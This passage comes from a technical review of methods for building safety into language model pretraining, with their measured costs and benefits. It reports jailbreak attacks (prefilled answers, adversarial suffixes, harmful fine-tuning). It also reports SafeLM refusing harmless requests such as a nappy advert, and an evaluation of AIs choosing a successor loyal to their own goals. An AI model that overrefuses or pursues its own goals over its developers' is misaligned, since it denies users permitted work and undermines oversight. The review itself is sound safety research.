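In the Wikipedia experiment, the model did as well on general subjects as an unrestricted one trained with about 5% less compute, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 6%. The weak filter left more training time for general subjects, and its model did better on them than the unrestricted one, so the gap between the method and the weak filter is more than 5%. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the method also did worse than the weak filter, but better than the strict one. However, it removed more biology than either filter.

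Selective Gradient Masking was about as durable as filtering. The researchers retrained each model on data that included biology until it matched the unrestricted baseline on that subject. This took 92 million tokens of biology each for Selective Gradient Masking and the strict filter, 85 million for the weak filter, and 13 million for the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford used.

A 5% penalty makes more sense for a developer that wants two versions of the model. If it keeps a copy from before the deletion, it can offer the full model to vetted laboratories without a second training run, which would cost far more than 5%. A developer that will only ever release the restricted model would probably do better with a filter, provided that the data is labelled accurately.

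### What developers have reported

Companies have published much less than researchers. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but that none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the result. OpenAI said it filtered biosecurity material for its open-weights model, which confirms that a major company thought the loss of capability acceptable, but it gave no figure for that loss. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic provided more information. In their experiment, some settings spared unrelated abilities, while others damaged the model's abilities in harmless chemistry and biology.

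According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and also trained a version without those cuts. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

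The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. The released model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced, and not far behind DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%.

Part of the explanation may be that Moonshot started from an existing base model. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as a successor to Kimi K3 that uses the same base and differs mainly in its post-training, which used much more reinforcement learning. If so, the cuts could not remove what the base model had already learned about attacks. The result shows the effect of restricting the later stages of training, and a filter applied from the first step might have had a larger effect.

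Hacking is also harder to filter out than virology. Breaking into a program requires reading unfamiliar code, working out how it will handle unexpected input, and writing and debugging a program of one's own, all of which software engineers do every day. Even if a filter removes descriptions of attacks, a model can learn these skills from ordinary programming text and from practice on ordinary programming tasks. Rathi and Radford point out a related weakness in their own classifier, which looks for text about a subject and may miss other text that contributes to the same ability.

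Moonshot's figures do not show whether the cuts harmed ordinary programming. Constantin reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. This score makes a disastrous loss unlikely. But the uncut version has no Terminal-Bench score, so a loss of two or three points would go undetected, and that would be enough to change the order of the leading models. Moonshot already has the matched baseline it would need to measure such a loss.

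### Why a full-scale filter might cost more

The claim that filtering barely reduces capability rests mostly on small models and on subjects that stand in for dangerous ones. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the baseline passed 50% on a public exam about hazardous biology, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. On a version without the most guessable questions, their baseline scored 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size with far more training, scored 65%. Filtering could remove more harmless knowledge, as well as more dangerous knowledge, from a model that knows more biology.

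Filtering might sacrifice more or less capability as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that filters became more effective with model size, at least up to 1.8 billion weights. They also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples a filter misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites research on deliberately corrupted training data in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of dangerous knowledge, a larger model needs a filter that misses fewer documents. The easiest way to miss fewer is to lower the threshold for removal, which also removes more harmless text.

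None of these experiments tested a developer who was running out of good text. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had to repeat only about a tenth of their documents to make up for the ones removed. Rathi and Radford's largest model needed something like 36 billion tokens, a small amount by current standards. A developer who has already used all the good scientific writing available can't replace a discarded virology paper with an equally useful one. For such a developer, the difference between discarding 1% of documents and 8% could matter a great deal, particularly if most of the 8% comes from the sciences. (Training only on licensed text is a much broader cut, with costs of its own.)

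O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Removing toxic text can even make a model easier to misuse. Hacking seems to fall in between, since it draws on both particular facts about software flaws and general programming skill.

A filtered model can still use dangerous knowledge that someone puts in the prompt. This weakens the protection, especially if the model can search the web, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model's help. It also lets a company that keeps its weights private restore some of the lost capability for chosen users without training a second model. For example, the company could filter virology out of the training data and give approved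 researchers a version connected to a virology database. A company that releases its weights can't control who connects the model to such sources. It is uncertain how much capability the researchers would regain, because the experiments tested whether a model could find an answer in a short passage, and research usually means combining many sources.

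## Teaching safe behaviour during pretraining

Harmful habits are harder to filter out of training data than facts, because a model can learn to insult people, give out private details or help with fraud from many kinds of text, much of it useful for other reasons. So developers who want to restrict such habits during pretraining tend to keep most of the text and change what the model learns from it. In matched comparisons, the better methods lowered scores on general language tests by about a point or less, though one of them reduced programming ability more. The recent methods also make models harder to misuse, but they give little protection once someone retrains the model on harmful examples.

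### Learning from scored text

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of building preferences into pretraining. It tested them on three separate aims: avoiding offensive language, not giving out personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows PEP 8, the language's official style guide. For each aim, an automatic checker gave every sentence or line of the training text a score, R. For offensive language, R was minus the estimated probability that a sentence was rude or disrespectful, so 0 was the best score and −1 the worst. The other two checkers counted personal details and style errors per character.

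The simplest method was filtering. The team dropped every document whose average score fell below a threshold, then repeated the remaining documents until the model had trained on the planned number of tokens.

Conditional training keeps all the text and puts a tag before each sentence, "good" if R is at least a threshold t and "bad" if it is lower. For a document with sentences s₁ to sₙ and tags c₁ to cₙ, training maximises

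log p(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …, cₙ, sₙ)

This method applies the ordinary pretraining objective to tagged text. The model still learns from the bad sentences, but it also learns which kind of sentence follows each tag. When someone uses the model, the software starts the text with the good tag and prevents the model from producing the bad tag.

Unlikelihood training uses the ordinary objective for good sentences, maximising log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. For every token in a bad sentence, it instead maximises α·log(1 − p), which lowers p. The constant α sets the strength of this penalty.

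The remaining two methods change how much each sentence counts. Reward-weighted regression multiplies a sentence's log-probability by exp(R/β), so sentences with lower scores count less, and a smaller β widens the difference. Advantage-weighted regression uses exp((R − V)/β), where V is the model's estimate of the expected score at that point, so a sentence counts for more if it scores better than expected. In the toxicity experiment β was 1, so under reward weighting even a sentence that was certainly toxic kept exp(−1), or 37%, of the weight of a harmless one. Reward weighting did little to reduce toxicity, as one would expect from such a mild penalty.

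### What the scores did to the models

For each method and each aim, the team trained a model with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens, alongside an ordinary model of the same size. Each model then generated 4,096 passages, which the team scored with the same checkers it had used on the training text. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the one with conditional training, a thirteenfold reduction. The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the results, so neither score would reflect any kind of abuse that it fails to detect.

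The team also used another language model to search for prompts that provoked bad behaviour. After ten rounds, the worst prompts for the ordinary model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the model trained with conditional training. The conditional model also did much better on average at withholding personal information, but a prompt consisting of a list of email addresses made it produce 0.058 personal details per character, more than the 0.036 drawn by the most effective prompt against the ordinary model.

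To measure capability, the team fine-tuned each language model on GLUE, a set of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives average scores as percentages. The team did not use GLUE for the models trained on code.

| Method | Trained to avoid toxicity | Trained to avoid personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
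| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network of the same design with no pretraining scored 53.4, so pretraining raised the score by about 19 points. Conditional training scored 0.7 points lower than standard pretraining in the toxicity experiment and 0.4 points higher in the other. Both differences are about as large as the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs, and the team pretrained only one model of each kind.

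The two weighting methods' very large losses in the toxicity column may come partly from a training setting. Those two models processed 1,024 sequences per weight update, while the others processed 64, so they made a sixteenth as many updates. In the personal-information experiment, where every model used 64, the weighting methods lost at most two points.

Filtering ranked first or second at improving behaviour on every aim. Its effect on capability depends on the measure. Korbak and colleagues calculated how far each model's predictions diverged from those of a much stronger model, GPT-3 for ordinary text and Codex for code. By this measure, filtering reduced capability more than any other method on two of the three aims, personal information and code style.

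Yet filtering was the best alternative to ordinary pretraining on HumanEval, which asks a model to write short programs and runs them to see whether they work. The alternatives trailed ordinary pretraining by more here than on the language tests, and with 100 attempts at each problem, only filtering matched it. Conditional training did no better than either weighting method. A developer of coding models should give HumanEval more weight than divergence from Codex, because a model that writes tidier code than Codex will diverge from it even if its programs work equally well. Conditional training is therefore a weaker choice for code than its language scores suggest.

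Scoring the text also takes computation. The toxicity classifier was about as large as the model being trained, so by the rule of thumb used above for SafeLM, scoring would have added roughly a third to the training computation. The added share would be far smaller for a larger model. It may also be unnecessary to score all the text. Korbak and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM 2 team obtained good results on toxicity by tagging only a fraction of the pretraining text.

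### Starting late

The same experiments include an early comparison of restricting from the start with restricting later. The team took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of pretraining and switched them to each of the five methods for the remaining 1.66 billion or 300 million tokens. On personal information, where a lower score is better, conditional training scored as follows:

| Start of conditional training | Tokens with tags | Personal details per character |
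|---|---|---|
| First step | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| After 50% of training | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| After 90% of training | 300 million | 0.0023 |

The paper lists 3.3 billion tokens beside the last score, and Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which includes the same experiments, repeats the figure. This must be a mistake, since 3.3 billion tokens is the entire training budget and the description of the set-up gives 300 million. The paper also describes the early start as two to three times more effective than the latest one, but the ratio between the printed scores is about 1.8.

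Starting early also made models more resistant to attack. An adversary needed ten rounds of searching to extract as much personal information from the model trained with tags from the first step as it extracted in one round from a model whose tagging began late.

Part of this advantage comes from how the late models had to learn the tags. Adding two new tags to a trained model's vocabulary made its behaviour and capability noticeably worse for about the first 100 million tokens, which is a third of the training left for the model that started at 90%. But even a tenth of the training budget is far more than most developers use for post-training, so a typical late restriction would have had less time to work than in either late model.

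The comparison gives little evidence on whether starting early reduces capability more than starting late. An appendix plots the divergence from GPT-3 or Codex for the models that switched halfway, but it doesn't give the values or include a plot for those that switched at 90%. Korbak and colleagues ran GLUE, HumanEval and the other capability tests only on models that used one method throughout. They therefore show that starting early improved behaviour and, at least on language tasks, reduced capability only a little compared with training without restrictions.

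### The SafeLM recipe

Much of the later work rewrites harmful text as well as tagging it. SafeLM, the 1.7-billion-weight model discussed above, is the fullest example. Maini and colleagues first had a language model and a smaller classifier each score every document for harm from 0 to 5. They kept the higher score because they preferred flagging harmless text to missing harmful text. One model they tried for scoring but rejected gave 4 out of 5 to a harmless article about motorised sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

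The score determined what happened to a document:

- The team kept documents that scored 0 as they were.
- They had a language model rewrite documents that scored 1 to 3. One example turns the caption of a 1920 postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.
- They turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines, says why and sometimes suggests an alternative. From these dialogues they then produced moral lessons in the style of articles and educational websites.

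The last part of the recipe is a harm tag, a special token that the team scattered at random through harmful passages until it made up 5% of their length. Unlike Korbak and colleagues' tags, it has no counterpart for good text. A text generation method called SafeBeam uses the tag to filter the model's output. It keeps several possible continuations going at once, discards the half where the model assigns the highest probability to the harm tag coming next, and picks the most likely text from the rest. This takes extra computation for every answer, so part of the recipe's overhead continues for as long as people use the model.

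### What SafeLM gained and lost

Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set that a model complies with. Before any post-training, it was 44% for a model trained on raw web text and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. Both models then received the same kind of safety post-training and refused nearly all harmful requests. The difference returned after benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data, here the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The table gives the attack success rate after benign fine-tuning for each version of the pretraining text, and the average score on nine capability tests where the team reports one. All figures are percentages.

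| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Capability average |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8 | 42.8 |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| With rewritten documents added | 33.6 | 43.5 |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1 | not reported |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0 | 42.9 |
| With harm tags added | 8.4 | not reported |

According to the paper's summary, attack success fell from 38.8% to 8.4% with no loss of performance. But the 8.4% is for the model with harm tags, which is missing from the capability table. The most heavily treated model with a capability score had an attack success rate of 20.0%. The harm tags may well have caused no loss of capability, but the published scores don't test this.

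Adding the rewritten documents raised the capability average by 0.8 points, and then adding the refusals and moral lessons lowered it by 0.6. More than half of that drop came from GSM8K, where the score fell from 7.7% to 4.7%. In the paper's own figures, the refusal dialogues lowered attack success by 8.5 points and the moral lessons by 5.1, although the paper credits the lessons with the largest safety gain.

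The harm tags lowered it by a further 11.6 points, and for them the timing mattered a great deal. When the team introduced the tags only during fine-tuning, the attack success rate after training on mathematics was about 30%, nearly four times the rate for tags in pretraining. (Sam and colleagues have since varied the starting point of the SafeLM recipe as a whole.)

These averages don't include refusals of harmless requests. Maini and colleagues tested 300 requests that only sounded harmful and found no increase in refusals, and even some improvement, although they mention "modest impacts on helpfulness" in their introduction.

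An outside test produced less favourable results. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave SafeLM 300 everyday requests. It responded helpfully to 88.7% of them, compared with 93.7% for a conventionally trained model of the same size. It refused to write an advertisement for nappies, saying it couldn't promote products, "especially those related to children's products", and refused to write a travel itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, calling it culturally inappropriate. On IFEval, which checks whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit, SafeLM scored 13.1% and the conventional model 27.4%.

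The two models also had different post-training, so the whole difference should not be attributed to safety pretraining. When SafeLM did answer, it often answered well. A judge preferred its responses to reference answers 38% of the time, compared with 23% for the conventional model, probably because SafeLM had trained on six times as much text.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on harmful instructions paired with harmful answers. Both complied with more than 75% of harmful requests afterward, and SafeLM complied with more than 60% even when it used SafeBeam. SafeLM's resistance to accidental damage from fine-tuning on mathematics problems therefore did not extend to a deliberate attack. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' doubts about filtering out general tendencies.

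### Why removing harmful text can backfire

Surprisingly, training only on the safest documents raised the attack success rate by five points, as the second row of the SafeLM table shows. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) similarly found that filtering out toxic text made models less likely to produce it but also worse at recognising it. A model that struggles to recognise toxic text is less suitable for content moderation, and it may also have more trouble avoiding such text when told to.

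In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li, Yida Chen and others added varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, to a small model's training data. Without further intervention, models trained on more of this text were more toxic, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly from other concepts. The researchers could therefore suppress toxicity during text generation with less damage to the models' other abilities. After this intervention, models trained on some toxic text had a better balance of low toxicity and general ability than models trained on clean text. A developer who releases the base model without the intervention, however, would be better off with the cleaner data.

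Removal can also fail because a model works out the harmful part itself. Li and colleagues demonstrated this using invented drugs and symptoms, so that they could control everything the model read. They classed a statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as acceptable, since a patient might ask about side effects. They classed the reverse, naming a drug that would cause heart failure, as harmful. They trained models with 135 million weights on about 2.5 billion tokens of such statements, then taught them to refuse harmful questions.

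One model that never saw a harmful statement in pretraining still answered 30.6% of the harmful questions correctly when an attacker supplied the beginning of its answer, and 43.2% after benign fine-tuning. It had learned the facts in the acceptable direction and could reverse them. When the harmful statements were instead rewritten as warnings, the model answered more of the questions correctly, 43.0% and 62.0% in the same two tests, presumably because the warnings still contained the facts.

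Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on acceptable questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Much of that drop came from the test's design, because one of its three kinds of acceptable question was about dangerous side effects, which the model no longer had any information about. The same problem would arise in real medicine, since a model with no information about overdoses can't warn patients about them.

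### Teaching a model to check itself

Li and colleagues' own method, safety reflection pretraining, keeps the original text and inserts safety labels into it. They divide each document into pieces of up to 100 words, label each piece using a small classifier with 600 million weights, and insert the label after the piece. The label is either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category such as violence. After an unsafe label, they also insert an end-of-text token, which trains the model to stop there. Post-training uses the same format, so the finished model labels the request before answering and labels its own answer as it generates it.

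A verdict always refers to the words just before it, so the method needs no special software to choose between continuations. SafeLM's harm tag, by contrast, appears at random places in a harmful passage and may come before the harmful part.

They trained a model of 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and compared it with a matched baseline that had the same post-training without verdicts. On six tests of knowledge and common sense, the model with verdicts averaged 46.8% and the baseline 47.6%. The model with verdicts scored slightly higher on IFEval, 28.1% to 27.4%, and responded helpfully to 96% of everyday requests, compared with 93.7% for the baseline. With only one run of each model, all of these differences could be due to chance, but the best available estimate is a loss of 0.8 points on the knowledge and common sense tests.

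Preparing the data takes extra computation. By the same rule of thumb, running the classifier on 100 billion tokens takes about 12% as much as training the model on them, and somewhat more if each piece of text comes with instructions for the classifier. For a model with 100 billion weights trained on the same text, the share would be about 0.2%. The verdicts also lengthen the training text and every answer by perhaps a few per cent. Spacing them further apart would reduce this, but in a smaller model, increasing the gap from 100 to 200 words raised the success rate of one kind of attack from 4% to 30%.

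Li and colleagues also separated the effect of verdicts in pretraining from their effect in post-training. They tested the models with two attacks. In the first, the attacker writes the first few characters of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. In the second, a program searches for a string of odd-looking text that makes the model comply when added to a request. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with under these attacks. DirectHarm4 and AdvBench are collections of such requests.

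| Where the verdicts appeared | Answer begun by attacker | Added text, DirectHarm4 | Added text, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2 | 21.2 | 35.7 |
| Pretraining only | 65.5 | 22.4 | 60.2 |
| Post-training only | 17.7 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Both | 7.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

Adding verdicts only in pretraining did not help, because ordinary post-training taught the model to answer without them. Adding them only in post-training gave more than four-fifths of the total improvement on every attack. Adding them in both stages stopped between 40% and 80% of the attacks that still succeeded after post-training alone. That is a real benefit, but a developer with a finished model could get most of the protection without repeating pretraining.

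The benefit of pretraining with verdicts may also shrink in larger models. Li and colleagues tested models with 135 million to 4 billion weights, and those trained on verdicts in both pretraining and post-training were the most robust at every size. But among models trained on verdicts only in post-training, the larger ones were much better at telling safe text from unsafe. The team suggests that adding verdicts to just the last part of the pretraining text might be enough for a large model.

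Safety reflection suits a company that keeps its weights private. In the main tests of fine-tuning attacks, the company mixed about 30 of its own examples into the customer's data and adjusted the prompt so that every answer began with a verdict. With these measures, the model complied with no harmful requests after benign fine-tuning and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Without them, as would be the case if anyone could download the weights, it complied with 20.8% and 79.5%.

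### Using a stronger model as teacher and judge

All the methods so far prepare the text in advance. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Meta that responds to what the model writes during training. It splits each document into chunks of 128 tokens, and the model's task is to write a good next chunk. The candidates are the original chunk, a stronger model's rewrite of it, and the trained model's own attempts. The stronger model also rates the candidates, and training moves the model towards the one rated highest. At first the model's own attempts are poor, so it learns from the original and rewritten text. Later, its own attempts start to be rated highest.

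The earlier part of the document stays unchanged, even if it is abusive or dangerous. This trains the model to follow a harmful beginning with a harmless continuation, as it must when a user tries to provoke it. A SafeLM-style rewrite of the whole document doesn't provide this training.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on a model with 1.4 billion weights. When they continued training an existing model, safety improved by 18.5% and factual accuracy by 36.2% compared with continued ordinary pretraining. When they started from random weights, safety improved by 14.4%. Writing quality also improved in both cases.

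This method takes a great deal of computation. In the safety experiments, the judge was a model with 8 billion weights. By the same rule of thumb as before, having it read a chunk once takes nearly twice as much computation as ordinary training on that chunk. It judged the safety of each of the model's attempts five times. If it reread the text each time, the safety judgements alone would take roughly ten times the computation of ordinary training for every attempt, not counting any written reasoning or the comparison of the candidates' quality. The ratio would be lower for a larger model with the same judge, but a developer training its largest model may have no stronger one to act as teacher.

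The gains in quality also make it hard to tell how much the emphasis on safety reduces capability. The model learned from a much stronger teacher and the baseline did not, so better writing could hide a loss caused by that emphasis. A matched baseline would use the same teacher, instructed to judge quality alone.

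## Choosing when the restriction begins

A developer can add rewritten documents, refusals or safety tags at any point in pretraining. Starting late means that revising them requires less retraining, but it may also change how much capability the model loses and how well the protection lasts. Both effects depend on how much the order of training text matters, which researchers studied long before anyone applied the question to safety.

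### What the order of training text is worth

A curriculum is a deliberate order in which a model sees its training data. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues popularised the idea in *Curriculum Learning* (2009), by analogy with schooling. In one experiment, they trained a small language model on passages containing only the 5,000 most common words, then widened the vocabulary in steps to 20,000. It ended up predicting words slightly better than a model trained on the full vocabulary from the start.

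Later results were less encouraging. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2021) tested thousands of orderings on image-recognition tasks and found that easy-to-hard orders helped only marginally. A random order did just as well if the pool of training images grew over time in the same way. Putting easy images first helped mainly when training time was short or the data contained many errors.

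Large language models usually train on each document only once, so order could matter more for them. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2026) sorted text by measures of difficulty such as readability and variety of vocabulary. In the early and middle parts of training, the sorted runs needed 18% to 45% fewer steps to reach the baseline's performance, but some lost some of this advantage in the last steps. Sorting the text only during a warm-up period and then using random order gave lasting gains of up to 3.5%.

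Part of the benefit came from leaving out the hardest text. In a control experiment, *Beyond Random Sampling* trained new models on a shuffled copy of the text that three sorted runs had used before their scores peaked. These models beat the ordinary baseline but not the sorted runs, so the rest of the benefit came from the order of the text.

Gains can be larger when text is scarce. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) ordered training examples by their estimated influence on the model. Its best curricula beat random order by 12.4 percentage points for a RoBERTa model, which learns by filling in missing words, and by 4.6 points for a Llama model, which predicts the next word as chatbots do.

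By contrast, the order of the training text seems to matter less in larger models. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 1 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. They sorted the text by how common its words are, the age at which people learn them, or the variety of its verbs. Sorting made training steadier in the smallest models, but the differences had narrowed by 410 million weights. Reversing the order based on verb variety in a small model lost much of the gain in accuracy. However, sorting by word frequency also put more computer code near the beginning and more general web pages near the end, so it is hard to attribute the effects to difficulty alone.

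Most of these gains are a few per cent, and they are largest for small models, short runs and limited training text. Moving a small batch of safety text from one end of pretraining to the other probably wouldn't change a large model's general ability by more than a few per cent.

### Why the learning rate matters

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. If θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, the simplest update at step t is

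θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ

Developers usually lower the learning rate, η, towards the end of training. This reduces the effect of random differences between batches of text, but also the effect of the text itself. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, lowered the rate from 0.003 to 0.00001 in their standard set-up. With the same gradient, a document seen at the very end would move the weights only 1/300 as far as one seen at the peak rate.

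Researchers trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens of data, which they sorted from lowest to highest quality. Sorting clearly beat random order when the learning rate stayed constant. The advantage shrank when the rate fell, and shrank more when it fell further or for longer. Lowering the rate less and averaging the weights of the last few saved copies of the model recovered the benefit. Together with sorting, these changes raised average test scores by 1.64% over random order with an ordinary learning rate schedule.

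Changing the learning rate schedule can reverse which start time is best. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs. In one experiment, a model with 630 million weights trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens, 10% of which were mathematics. When the learning rate fell throughout this second period, the model learned mathematics best if the researchers introduced it early and mixed it with web text, but when the rate stayed constant, saving all the mathematics for the end worked best. The best schedules kept the rate high until well after the mathematics had been introduced and lowered it only over the last 10% to 40% of the period that included mathematics.

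Two other projects found similar effects. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), extra curated text in the final 10% of training gave the best score when the learning rate stayed level until then, but slightly lowered the score when the rate declined gradually from the beginning. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measured a finished model's loss on each part of its training text. With some schedules, the loss was lowest on text from well before the end of training, and that was also the best place to put high-quality text.

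None of this work used safety data, but training on a refusal updates the weights in the same way as training on a mathematics problem. An experiment that compares early and late safety training may therefore be comparing a high learning rate with a low one.

### Starting the SafeLM recipe at four points

Sam and colleagues varied when the SafeLM recipe began. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten documents, refusals and harm tags at the first step, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until the recipe began, the models trained only on text scored as safe. The runs used SmolLM2's learning-rate schedule, which stays level until the last tenth of training, so the rate was still high even at the latest start. Each run used 32 processors for six or seven days, which would cost about $10,000 at the $2 per processor-hour used above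 for Olmo 3.

| Start of the recipe | Share of training that used it | Average capability score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 100% | 37.2 |
| After 20% | 80% | 36.7 |
| After 60% | 40% | 35.6 |
| Never | 0% | 36.1 |

The model that started at the first step has the highest score, when it should have the lowest if early safety data interfered with learning language. This is only weak evidence that an early start improves capability. The model's scores on the seven tests total 8.0 points more than those of the model that never used the recipe, but 6.7 of those points come from TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. Without TriviaQA, the average gap falls from 1.1 points to 0.2.

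TriviaQA is also the test where the content of the training text should matter most. A model trained only on safe documents doesn't learn the facts in the unsafe ones, while rewriting keeps many of those facts. The gap may therefore come from what text the models were trained on rather than when. The model that started at 60% was trained on some of the rewritten text and still scored half a point below the model trained on none of it, so a difference of that size could easily be chance.

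The safest time to start the restriction depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, which picks at random among the ten most likely tokens, starting after 20% or 60% gave the lowest attack success rates both before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, the 20% start was safest. With SafeBeam, which relies on the harm tags, starting at the first step was safest in all three cases.

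SafeBeam sometimes worked better when the restriction began later, though. Against attack text found by automated search, it protected the models whose restriction began after 20% or 60% of training much better than the other two. With ordinary sampling, the start time made no noticeable difference to how well the attack worked.

The earliest start probably helps SafeBeam because the method depends on how well the model predicts the harm tag, and an early start gives the model more training in that prediction. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activity was also best at separating safe from harmful text when the tags had been present throughout. For ordinary sampling, the team suggests that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it understands language, and may learn shallow rules if it gets them too early. The experiments don't test this explanation.

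Starting the restriction earlier did not make the models much less helpful. With ordinary sampling, models restricted earlier complied slightly more often with harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, but more of their remaining answers were helpful.

The first version of the paper concluded that starting earlier was generally better. The second version concluded instead that the best time to start depends on the generation method, so a summary based on the first version overstates the case for starting immediately.

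The experiment also can't show whether a developer should restrict a model early or train it freely and restrict it later, because none of its four models began on ordinary web text. One was trained with the full recipe from the first step, and the other three began on filtered text. Korbak and colleagues' late-tagged models began on ordinary text, and they were worse at withholding personal details.

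The effect of start time is also hard to separate from the effect of quantity, because the model that started 60% of the way through pretraining saw only 40% as much treated text as the one that started at the beginning. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter too, since safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of treated text. Their argument would be more convincing with several pretraining runs for each start time, because their error bars for attack success come only from sampling each model's answers five times.

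### Adding examples of well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested late starts on a model that had trained without restrictions. They suspected that language models learn how an AI is supposed to behave partly from stories and articles about AI, many of which describe deception or a struggle for control. To counter this, they generated documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well, often after considering a harmful option. These documents made up about 1% of the training text for models with 6.9 billion weights.

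The team measured behaviour using 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Articles and similar sources supplied 2,671 of the questions, and the new documents covered the situations in them. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the team generated no documents for them.

The paper compares three start times. One model saw the new documents throughout 550 billion tokens of pretraining and midtraining, and another saw them only in the 50 billion tokens of midtraining. A third saw them only in an extra billion tokens after midtraining, half of which were new documents and half repeated midtraining text. The paper calls this extra stage the final 1% of training, but a billion tokens out of 551 billion is closer to 0.2%. The first model saw about 5.5 billion tokens of the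 new documents, and the other two saw about 500 million each.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer to the questions from articles, and its average score on seven capability tests after post-training. In the fourth column, the prompt told the model it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. All figures are percentages.

| When the documents appeared | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with the prompt | Capability |
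|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 | 49 |
| Throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 | 45 |
| Midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 | 47 |
| Extra billion tokens | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 | 47 |

The improvement carried over to the textbook questions, so the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions. On the textbook questions, the rate before post-training fell from 39.6% to 5.9% with documents throughout and to 0.6% with the extra billion tokens.

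Before post-training, adding the documents later in training worked better. After post-training, the model trained with documents throughout did best, but the one with the extra billion tokens came within about two points of it with a tenth as much new text. The model given documents only in midtraining kept half of the improvement without the prompt and about four-fifths with it. Tice and colleagues say that midtraining captures most of the benefit, which is true before post-training but afterwards only with the prompt.

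It is unclear why the extra billion tokens worked better than midtraining, because the documents not only came later but also made up half of the text instead of 1%. The small lead for using documents throughout training may not be reliable. When the team repeated the experiment on models whose other training text contained little discussion of AI, the extra billion tokens gave the lowest rate after post-training, 11.9%, compared with 15.6% for using documents throughout.

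Documents about AIs that behave badly also had more effect near the end of training. After post-training, the model that had seen them throughout chose the misaligned answer 26.9% of the time, less often than the model that had seen no added documents. The rate was 44.6% for the model that saw the bad examples only in midtraining and 45.7% for the one that saw them in the extra billion tokens. A developer with limited time for checking data should probably spend it on the last stages, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtering results also suggest.

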